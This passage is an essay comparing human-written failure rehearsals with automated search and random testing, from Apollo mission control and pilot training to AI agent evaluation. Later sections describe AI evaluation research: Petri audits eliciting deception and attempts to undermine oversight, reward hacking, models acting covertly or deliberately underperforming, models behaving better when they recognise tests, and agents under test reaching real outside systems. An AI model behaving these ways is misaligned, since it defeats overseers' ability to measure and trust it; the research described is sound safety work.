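For training, a failure matters if it is reasonably likely to happen, does serious harm, and leaves a well-prepared crew or agent something useful to do. Supervisors, random draws and learned adversaries all find some failures like this. Comparing them requires knowing how many of the failures each method selected later happened, how many real failures it missed, and what resources it used. Nobody seems to have these figures for the Apollo crews. For artificial agents, researchers have measured the resources used fairly well, but they have rarely checked whether the failures they found went on to happen in use.

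### What the Apollo memoirs leave out

Miller names six rehearsed failures that later happened in some form: the Agena tank leak, the problem with Glenn's heat shield, the power loss at Cape Canaveral, the loss of two engines on the S-II, a limited version of the Apollo 13 failure, and the computer overload. He says that so many rehearsed problems occurred in flight that the controllers stopped complaining about particular failures.

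The list is impressive, but people remember a rehearsed failure much better if it later happened. The list also starts from the rehearsals, so it leaves out real failures that nobody had rehearsed.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the simulators could produce 5,000 different failures, 300 of which eventually happened in flight, and the supervisors rehearsed 600. If they had drawn those 600 at random, they could have expected

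600 × 300 / 5,000 = 36

of them to come true. Six hits would then be much worse than chance, and a hundred would be excellent. Miller's account is compatible with either, because he gives examples and not a total.

A fair count would need:

1. a complete list of the rehearsed cases, written before each flight;
2. a complete list of the failures in flight, with some measure of how serious each one was;
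3. a rule for deciding when a rehearsal matches a real failure;
4. an equally long list chosen in another way, for example from Marshall's part-by-part analysis.

The matching rule would be hard to agree on. Matching failures by effect makes the program-alarm rehearsal before Apollo 11 a hit, but matching them by cause makes it a miss, because nobody had rehearsed the radar fault. The first list may no longer exist, although Miller thought in 2013 that Kranz still had a copy of the cases for MA-7. With that copy, a historian could try the method on one flight.

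Even a complete count would undervalue some rehearsals. If a rehearsal exposes a weakness and engineers fix it, the failure never happens, so a very useful rehearsal is counted as wasted.

### Finding rare crashes faster

Software can log every test of an artificial agent, so the comparison doesn't depend on memory. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested agents that DeepMind had trained for two tasks. In one, the agent drove a simulated car round a randomly shaped track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell.

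The finished agents failed too rarely for an adversary to learn much from them. However, earlier versions had failed far more often, and the training logs showed where. The researchers used these logs as follows:

1. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions.
2. Software drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and the network rated them. This took very little computing.
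3. The agent attempted only the one that the network rated most dangerous.
4. The software repeated steps 2 and 3 until the agent failed.

The table gives the median results for five agents per task. The times for the guided search include training the network.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes, guided | Time, random | Time, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | about 6 minutes |
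| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | about 76 minutes |

The humanoid agents had trained for just under 300,000 episodes. By the earlier rare-event arithmetic, a random test of that length would have about one chance in 15 of finding no failures. Random testing was also poor at comparing agents. When the researchers tested 50 versions of the humanoid agent at random, 36 never failed, so the test could not rank them. The guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing led to.

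The guided search also seems to have covered the different kinds of failure rather than finding one kind over and over. The researchers used the same network to estimate how often each agent failed, and such an estimate goes badly wrong if the search neglects some kinds of failure. On the humanoid task, getting the estimate within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

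Replaying the starting poses from which an agent had failed during training usually beat random testing. With one of the five agents, though, it found no failures, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others. An airline that tests its pilots only on past accidents could similarly miss the situations they still can't handle.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) found similar reductions in testing in an independent study of a car's braking system, *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*. Averaged over ten failures, random testing needed 30,298 episodes to find each one, the DeepMind method needed 24, and their own method, which generated new cases resembling earlier failures, needed six. However, they found that the quality of the DeepMind predictor varied widely between training runs. Their method could also have learned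 from cases written by experts, but they did not try this.

There is therefore strong evidence that guided search is faster. But the search covers only tracks and poses that the designers' random generator can produce, and it relies on the finished agent failing in much the same ways as its earlier versions. Human judgement also made a large difference in the DeepMind study. The researchers trained the driving agents on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, which alone cut the crash rate about 20-fold.

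### Searching for likely collisions

A fast search can still waste time if it finds failures that would never happen. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for the most likely way to reach a failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects converging aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

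The search chose the pilots' own manoeuvres, second by second, and tried to maximise

score = bonus for a near collision − closest distance if there was none + sum of log p,

where p is the probability of each manoeuvre, taken from a statistical model of US radar data. The distance term rewards near misses, as the search for broken safety rules did. The last term favours ordinary flying. If one sequence of manoeuvres has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, their logarithms are about −6.9 and −13.8, so the search prefers the first if both end in a near collision.

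The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions in the same computing time.

Many of these near collisions would be very rare in real flight. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. They would probably be even rarer than the model indicated, because the simulator left out the effect of ACAS X's initial alerts to pilots about nearby traffic. A more important case involved three aircraft that each received conflicting messages from the other two. All three got the same instruction, and following it did nothing to separate them vertically. Lee and colleagues reported this and learned that the developers already knew about it.

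That is equally good evidence for the search, which found a real defect without anyone pointing to it, and for the experts, who had already found it.

The search was perhaps more useful for comparing ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches for encounters that ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and found ten. They found 22 that ended in a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which avoids many unnecessary alarms but left too little time to respond in some encounters with fast climbs or descents. Engineers can use such examples to decide whether fewer unnecessary alarms justify the risk of alerting later.

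*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. It also notes that such methods offer no guarantees, because they may not cover every scenario.

### Newer tests, including some with planted faults

One way to find out what a method misses is to plant faults and count how many it finds. *AdaT²* (2026) did this with conversational agents for an airline and a shop. It reversed eight of each agent's rules and ran three automatically generated sets of tests.

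| Set of tests | Airline faults found | Shop faults found |
|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Direct baseline | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

All three sets missed the same four faults in the shop, including one about when to transfer a customer to a human and another about the accepted reasons for cancelling an order. The experiment is small, but it shows that automated methods can all miss the same faults, a common complaint about experts. It is also limited because people can plant only the faults they have thought of, a problem the Apollo supervisors would have recognised.

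*CART* (2026) compares two ways of testing language models, replaying prompts that people had selected beforehand and using an adaptive search to rewrite those prompts. The search had its largest advantage where the original prompts had found almost no failures, so a fixed list can make a model look safer than it is. Because the search started from the selected prompts, the result supports combining people's cases with a search, but doesn't show that a search would work without them.

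More tests are not necessarily better. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) examines a fixed plan of 233 tests for a computing platform. Each test checked one layer, and together they covered only 7 of the 34 connections between components. Adding a single scenario that crossed several layers raised this to 14. But covering a connection only means a test has exercised it, and a fault there might never occur or might do no harm.

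None of these comparisons sets experts' cases against a search and then waits to see which failures happen in service.

### Failures the simulator cannot represent

The main argument for using experts is that a search can't find what the simulator can't represent. *SPHINX* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, where people design the range of scenarios that a search explores. The ACAS X experiments had the same limitation. Every simulated pilot obeyed the system's first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, so the search could not have found a collision caused by a pilot who ignored an instruction.

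An expert can introduce failures that the simulator doesn't model. Mercury's supervisors, for example, could walk up to a controller and tell him that his console was dead. An expert can also insert a symptom without knowing its cause, as the program-alarm rehearsal showed.

Another weakness of searching for likely failures is that the search relies on someone's estimate of what is likely. With the wrong odds for the Saturn V's engines, it would have led to the same mistake that Marshall's engineers made before Apollo 6.

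However, engineers can also have a search insert symptoms, such as false sensor readings, dead consoles or the unexplained pushes in Pinto and colleagues' experiments. Unlike a search, experts can notice that something is missing from the list of possible failures and add it.

The choice of symptom also matters. *LAST-V2X* (2026) tests safety software in cars that exchange radio messages. Only 7 of its first 50 scenarios produced a valid failure. The software could detect or tolerate most missing, late or outdated messages, but wrong information that looked valid was more likely to change how a car drove. An expert whose script only cuts off the data may therefore be testing the easier problem.

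One argument for automated search is that experts share blind spots and write few cases. People who have taken the same courses and attended the same meetings tend to believe the same things, as did the specialists who ruled out Apollo's program alarms. A program will also try combinations that an engineer might be embarrassed to suggest. Experts are slow, too. Nine launch aborts in a day was remarkable for Miller's group in Houston, while the DeepMind search ran 33 episodes in about six minutes once it had its predictor.

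Both criticisms seem to me only partly right, because they concern different jobs. The first job is deciding what could go wrong, and the second is finding the timing, severity and combination of failures that defeat a particular trainee. There is good evidence that programs do the second job better than random testing, and they can make far more attempts than people. We have no comparable measurement for the first job, but the examples suggest that people who know the operation do it better, particularly if they come from more than one group.

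### People write the situation and a program varies it

Mixed methods work roughly like the system for testing self-driving software described in *Txt2Sce* (2025). A language model turns written accident reports into 33 starting scenarios. Software then takes these apart, changes the pieces and recombines them into 4,373 valid scenarios, or about 130 for each original. Running these on Autoware, a self-driving system, produced various kinds of unexpected behaviour, some of which the researchers traced to specific defects in the code. The number of defects found is a better measure of success than the number of scenarios, since hundreds of variants may expose the same defect.

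*Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a failure that a program has already found by altering scenarios, much as random testing would. It uses evidence about the root cause, which can come from people inspecting the run, to write variants that should fail for the same reason. These are useful after a repair, because a close variant may still cause a crash if the engineers have fixed only the exact scenario that failed. Someone still has to run each variant to see whether it fails.

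The *LAST-V2X* experiment shows more clearly what the variation adds. Seven scenarios produced a valid failure at first, and refining the other 43 raised the total to 32. A search that adjusted details such as the timing of the fault succeeded with 23 of the 43, after a median of eight runs. It could not fix a test whose basic idea was wrong, so a second process, called self-reflection, rewrote the idea. In most of the 18 scenarios that still produced no valid failure, the cars either stayed safe or failed even when communication worked, so the fault made no difference.

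A language model can also write the starting scenario. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), 87% of the best language model's driving scripts ran, compared with almost all of those written by human experts. The experts had no time limit and could keep correcting their scripts, and the models are now old. More importantly, a script that runs may not test anything useful.

### Petri

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, divides the work in the same way to test how language models behave. A person writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation. In one example, an AI financial adviser finds files showing that its owners will update it the next day to recommend high-risk investments to every client, because these earn higher fees. A second model, the auditor, invents the documents, plays the user and simulates the tools. If one approach fails, the auditor can return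 to an earlier point in the conversation and try another, much as an airline instructor can with a stored snapshot. A third model scores the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports tests of 14 models with 111 seeds, which brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour. It also reports that models at the time were not particularly good at inventing strategies from scratch, but were effective at turning one seed into a set of variants. This fits the division of labour suggested above, but it is the developers' impression rather than a measurement. Newer models may also be better at inventing strategies.

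People still come up with the scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and reports that most of the work is thinking broadly about possible scenarios, for instance by studying real incidents and talking to colleagues. In Anthropic's later work on misbehaving agents, researchers again thought up the situations and wrote them as simulated deployments before running them in Petri. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the version it now develops with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, comes with more than 170 seeds.

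A model that detects it is being tested may behave better, so the scenarios have to be believable. For *Petri 2.0*, people rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail, and a program checked the auditor's moves and sent back implausible ones. On Claude models, the rewriting alone reduced how often the model mentioned being tested by a median of 21.7%, the program alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are among the few measurements of what people and software each contribute, but they measure realism, not the number of failures found. The changes also made some of the temptations so inconspicuous that the models missed them, and the situation the researchers wanted to test never arose.

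Petri's scores also depend heavily on what information the auditor is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on coding tasks that could not be done honestly. A panel of models scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. When the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, the average score for one pair of auditor and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it had transcripts of the tested model's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the score for another pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1.

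The transcripts came with a summary of the benchmark, in which people explained how models might cheat, and supplying the summary alone produced most of the increase. It apparently helped the auditor more than the examples of this model's behaviour did. There were only about 20 runs for each combination, and neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours that Slater and colleagues studied. Still, the differences were large enough that a low score may mean the auditor had too little information. Petri can show that a model can fail in a certain way, but its scores are a poor guide to how often the model will do so in use.

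## Whether rehearsal helps with failures nobody rehearsed

Neither experts nor a search will find every failure in advance, so much of the value of rehearsal depends on transfer, the effect of training in one situation on performance in another. The most informative experiment with pilots suggests that varied practice helps with a new failure if the same principle solves both the new failure and the practiced ones, but it gives little evidence that practice helps with unrelated failures. Artificial agents seem to have a similar limit. In at least one accident, a wrong lesson from the simulator probably carried over to a real flight.

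### The same failure in an unfamiliar form

Transfer should be easiest from a practised failure to the same failure in a different form. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested this with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists the events as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 pilots responded correctly when these events came as they did in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same events came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

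Geven's explanation is that the usual drills don't give pilots practice in recognizing failures. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail can have the right response ready without working out what is wrong.

The experiment had no untrained pilots for comparison, so it does not show that the drills were useless. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder for reasons other than surprise. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

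Researchers tried to isolate the effect of surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Each pilot had just practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls, and had repeated the last one until he got it right. To make the stall without a warning unexpected, the researchers told the pilots that they would be judging illusions of disorientation. They asked each pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale next to the throttles, and as he looked down, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

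The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. They had practised the procedure in the same session, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten it. But the researchers had also drawn the pilots' eyes away from the instruments, so distraction may account for part of the difference.

### Varied and predictable practice

Dutch researchers then tested less predictable practice as a remedy. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them hardly knew. When one engine on such an aircraft fails, the other swings it sideways and rolls it. Below about 80 knots, the control surfaces are too weak to stop this, and adding power on the good engine makes it worse.

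Each pilot spent about half an hour on 14 short runs with a failed engine or rudder. The instructor told ten of them what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each version several times before moving on. For the other ten, the type of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind kept changing. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and learned the cause and the remedy after their first attempt.

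In the test, the right engine slowly lost more than half its power, the left engine briefly faltered, and then the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately but never together, and they had not practised landing with an engine failure.

| Result | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
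| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with a helpful difference in power between the engines | 18% | 46% |
| Average time to identify an unrelated fault | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |

Four pilots from the predictable group lost control in the air. Three from that group made the problem worse by adding power when the aircraft stopped responding to the roll controls.

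Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference in landings. Suppose 11 of the 20 pilots would have landed safely after either kind of practice. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 pilots into two groups of ten, and only 506 of them put nine or more of those 11 in the varied group. The chance is therefore

506 / 184,756 ≈ 1 in 365.

The groups were not completely random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance them. These were two instructors and a pilot with extra experience of light twin-engined aircraft. All three went into the predictable group, so any effect should have favoured that group. A more serious limitation is that the test came soon after the practice, while an airline needs the benefit to last for months.

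The unrelated fault in the last row of the table comes closest to a failure that nobody rehearsed. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Nothing in the practice had prepared either group for this fault. The varied group identified it 18 seconds sooner on average, but with only nine usable results in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

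The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise alike, and for that purpose the lack of a clear difference is reassuring. It also suggests that the varied group had learned how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, rather than how to deal with surprises in general. Longer training might achieve more. For now, the result is a reason to doubt the boldest claim for competencies, which is that a finite number of them should prepare pilots for an infinite number of situations. Airbus' *Training Pilots for Resilience* makes this claim but cites no trial to support it.

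Some instructors worry that pilots who fly past stall warnings in training will learn to ignore them. Landman, Mol and colleagues (*Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, 2023) divided 40 airline pilots into two groups. One group slowed the aircraft and flew on through successive warnings before recovering. The other took over a paused simulation in which the warning was already active, and recovered at once.

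In a later surprise stall, the pilots who had flown past the warnings reacted after 2.36 seconds on average and the others after 2.49, so the results showed no sign of the feared delay. The first group also pushed the nose down less abruptly and recognised stalls better, although the difference in recognition fell just short of statistical significance and the group felt more time pressure. The researchers conclude that experiencing how a stall develops helps pilots. The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the evidence against the feared harm, because a gentler push is not always a better recovery.

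Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) note in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* that earlier studies disagree about how much unexpectedness harms performance. In their first experiment, 27 trainees strayed further from the target speed, height and heading after a stall than after an instrument failure. But a stall disturbs an aircraft's speed and height however well the pilot responds, so this result is weak evidence about whether rehearsal transfers to unrehearsed failures.

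Pilots can also rehearse the reaction to surprise itself. In an experiment with 40 two-pilot crews, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, some crews spent an hour practising a fixed sequence: pitch to the horizon, power to 80 percent, level the wings, analyse the problem, then decide. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple technique for unexpected situations that the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR developed with the airline KLM. A sequence like this is attractive because the pilot can start it before knowing what has failed, but it can be wrong for a particular failure. In the test with the weak engine, setting both throttles to 80 percent at low speed could have made the pilot lose control of the aircraft.

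### From the simulator to the aircraft

All the pilots in these experiments took their tests in a simulator, usually the one they had just practised in. Such tests can show that one kind of practice works better than another when researchers control everything else, but not how many real aircraft the better practice would save.

There is much less evidence from real flights. According to *Preliminary Results of an Experiment to Evaluate Transfer*, an FAA-funded study, many airlines taught pilots to recover from an upset (an unintended extreme attitude or loss of control), but little research seemed to show that this worked. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots reported that training helped them recognise disorientation in flight. But these are the pilots' own opinions, and the interviews could not include pilots who died because of disorientation.

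The FAA's new stall training can't fully explain why the record on stalls looks better, because the run without accidents began several years before the training. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* reports that, with some caveats, no airline pilot has had an accident through mismanaging a stall since 2009. It also mentions incidents in 2012 and 2013, before the FAA introduced the training, in which regional airline pilots pulled back on the controls but eventually recovered.

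### When the wrong lesson carries over

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 flew into the wake of a Boeing 747 shortly after leaving New York. The first officer of the Airbus A300-600 pushed the rudder pedals hard to one side and then the other, several times in a few seconds. The tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2004 that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs" had loaded the fin beyond what it was designed to bear. The two contributing factors it named were the aircraft's rudder system, whose pedals needed little force and became more sensitive at higher speeds, and the airline's own upset-recovery course, the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program.

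In one of the course's simulator exercises, the wake of a large jet rolled the aircraft steeply. The simulator temporarily weakened the effect of the controls so that the pilot could not stop the roll too early. The NTSB found that this exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what a wake does, led him to associate wakes with aggressive recoveries, and taught him to use the controls in ways that would produce a very different response in flight. A pilot who presses a pedal in the simulator and sees little happen will naturally press harder. In the real aircraft, the same movement swings the nose at once, and the pilot may then push the opposite pedal to correct.

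We can't know how the first officer would have reacted without the course. A captain who had flown with him earlier told investigators that the first officer had used the rudder aggressively in another wake and had said the course taught him to do so. That is fairly strong evidence of a connection. But many pilots took the same course without such an accident, and the airline blamed the rudder's sensitivity.

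The instructors had chosen a realistic danger, since aircraft do fly into wakes, but the way they made the exercise hard enough to be useful caused the harm. Simulating a failure by changing how the controls respond carries a similar risk, because the trainee learns from the altered response as well as from the failure.

Carbaugh, a Boeing pilot whom the FAA (2022) quotes, says that pilots in training often flew the approach to a stall as a scripted precision manoeuvre to prepare for a check. The training often stressed holding altitude, so pilots learned to add full power and keep the nose up. This can prolong a stall, and most stall accidents begin high enough for the pilot to lower the nose and recover safely. Examiners had chosen something easy to measure, and pilots became good at it, much as an artificial agent does when its reward is badly chosen.

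### Agents outside their training range

The varied practice in the Dutch experiment was a small version of the random variation engineers use to train artificial agents, and the results were similar. The varied group took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor judging the two methods by the practice session might well have picked the worse one. The drone network that Ferede and colleagues trained without variation likewise did well only in simulation.

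Variation helped the drones only up to a point, since even a 30% range did not prepare a network to fly the larger one.

An invented example may help to explain why an agent can do well inside its range and badly outside it. Suppose a drone's motors deliver k times their normal thrust. To hover, the agent has to command 1/k times the normal amount. It trains on values of k between 0.8 and 1.2, and learns a straight-line rule that is exact at both ends:

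command = 2.083 − 1.042 × k.

Between those values, the thrust is off by at most about 4%. If damage then reduces k to 0.5, the agent should command twice the normal amount, but the rule gives only 1.56 times, so the drone gets 78% of the thrust it needs and sinks.

Another agent might learn to add thrust until the drone stops sinking. It would cope with k = 0.5 as long as the motors had enough power to spare, even though it had never trained with such weak motors. The two agents could get nearly identical scores in training, so the engineers could not tell from the scores which kind they had. Pilots who have memorised which pedal to push are like the first agent.

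OpenAI's robot hand, which partly recovered after the researchers disabled a joint, behaved a little like the second agent.

Adversarial training can also help agents handle problems they haven't practiced. Pinto and colleagues' robots generally coped better with changes in mass and friction after practicing against pushes. These problems again look different but need a similar response. But even the agents that Dennis and colleagues trained with a regret adversary usually failed in unfamiliar mazes designed by people.

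The 2026 experiments with language-model agents provide better evidence about new tasks than about new kinds of failure. In *Bench2Robust*, for example, training with faulty tools modestly improved a small model's performance on retail tasks it had not trained on.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a much larger effect in September 2025. They trained models to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is impressively broad transfer if the model behaves the same way outside tests, but the models often showed that they knew they were being tested.

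Pilots have a great advantage over most of these agents because they have so much earlier experience. The varied group learned something useful about uneven thrust from 14 runs, but its members had already flown more than 9,000 hours on average. Each of Ferede's drone networks started untrained and made at least 83,000 attempts.

### What changes after a failed rehearsal

After rehearsing program alarms before Apollo 11, the controllers understood the alarms better and had Garman's list of them. A colleague who had missed the rehearsal could read the list, and anyone who disagreed with an entry could argue about it before the flight.

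Pilots can also learn from another crew's emergency. Airbus describes an A300 cargo aircraft that lost all three hydraulic systems when a missile hit its left wing. The captain realised at once that he would have to steer with the engines, because he remembered another crew that had done so a few years earlier. He changed the power of both engines together to control pitch and speed, and used more power on one side to bank. The aircraft landed with no injuries. Airbus presents this as a case of resilience, but the captain was equally applying a very specific lesson from the earlier emergency.

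When an artificial agent fails, the training software changes the policy's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in its network. In its simplest form, the update is

new θ = old θ + α × g,

where θ is the list of parameters, g is the direction of change that would raise the estimated average reward fastest, and α is the size of the step. The software usually combines many episodes in one update, so a single crash changes the numbers only slightly. Nothing in the new list says "check the guidance before you abort". An engineer who wants to know what the agent has learned usually has to test it again.

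One great advantage of parameters is that engineers can copy them exactly. A thousand identical drones can have the improved policy within minutes, whereas pilots would each have to attend the course, and some would misunderstand it. But the copied parameters may be of little use to a different machine, as with the larger drone. An update can also make an agent worse at what it could already do, as happened when the better-prepared model in the *SENTINEL* experiments was trained on general tasks.

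Written lessons can also spread mistakes. The airline's upset-recovery course reached its pilots because people could teach it to one another. But other people could examine it afterwards, and the NTSB identified the exercise it thought was at fault.

The contrast is weaker for language-model agents, which can use a written lesson without any change to their parameters. In *Bench2Robust*, a running record of failures and some written advice helped the untrained model more than training did. Engineers can read and correct such lessons, just as the Apollo controllers could. And some of what a pilot learns, such as how hard to press a pedal, is difficult to put into a rule.

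### Knowing that it is a simulation

Casner says that in most emergency drills "people know exactly what's coming and when". Even a pilot who doesn't know the script expects some kind of trouble in a simulator and knows that it can't kill anyone. Expecting trouble probably makes pilots respond faster than they would in flight, and knowing they are safe makes them calmer. Both effects would make pilots look better in the simulator than they really are.

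Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) measured some of the effect of being startled in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight simulated scenarios while listening to numbers and clicking a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. For each extra point on a five-point scale of startle, their answers were 49 milliseconds slower. Dealing with an engine failure slowed their answers by about 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off. The researchers think the pilots were probably less startled than they would have been in a real emergency, because they knew there was no threat.

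Comparisons between two kinds of practice are less vulnerable to this problem. In the experiment with varied practice, both groups knew they were in a simulator, so this knowledge alone cannot explain why nine pilots in one group landed and two in the other did. But it could have made both groups perform better than they would in a real flight.

The expectation is hard to remove. The story about disorientation worked, but the researchers had excluded any pilot who had taken part in such an experiment before. An airline that sees the same pilots every year would soon run out of convincing stories.

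AI models that recognise a test pose a different problem because they may choose to behave differently during it, whereas a pilot wants to land safely in both the simulator and the aircraft. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, and that unawareness made them more common.

This could make training look more successful than it was. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is

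0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

If further training merely teaches it to recognise 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could still be 10%. These figures are invented. The actual fall from 13% to 0.4% may well include a genuine improvement, but the test results alone can't show how large it was.

The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, for example by giving the agent working software and network access. This is also risky, because a rehearsal is safe only if its effects stay inside the simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached real outside systems.
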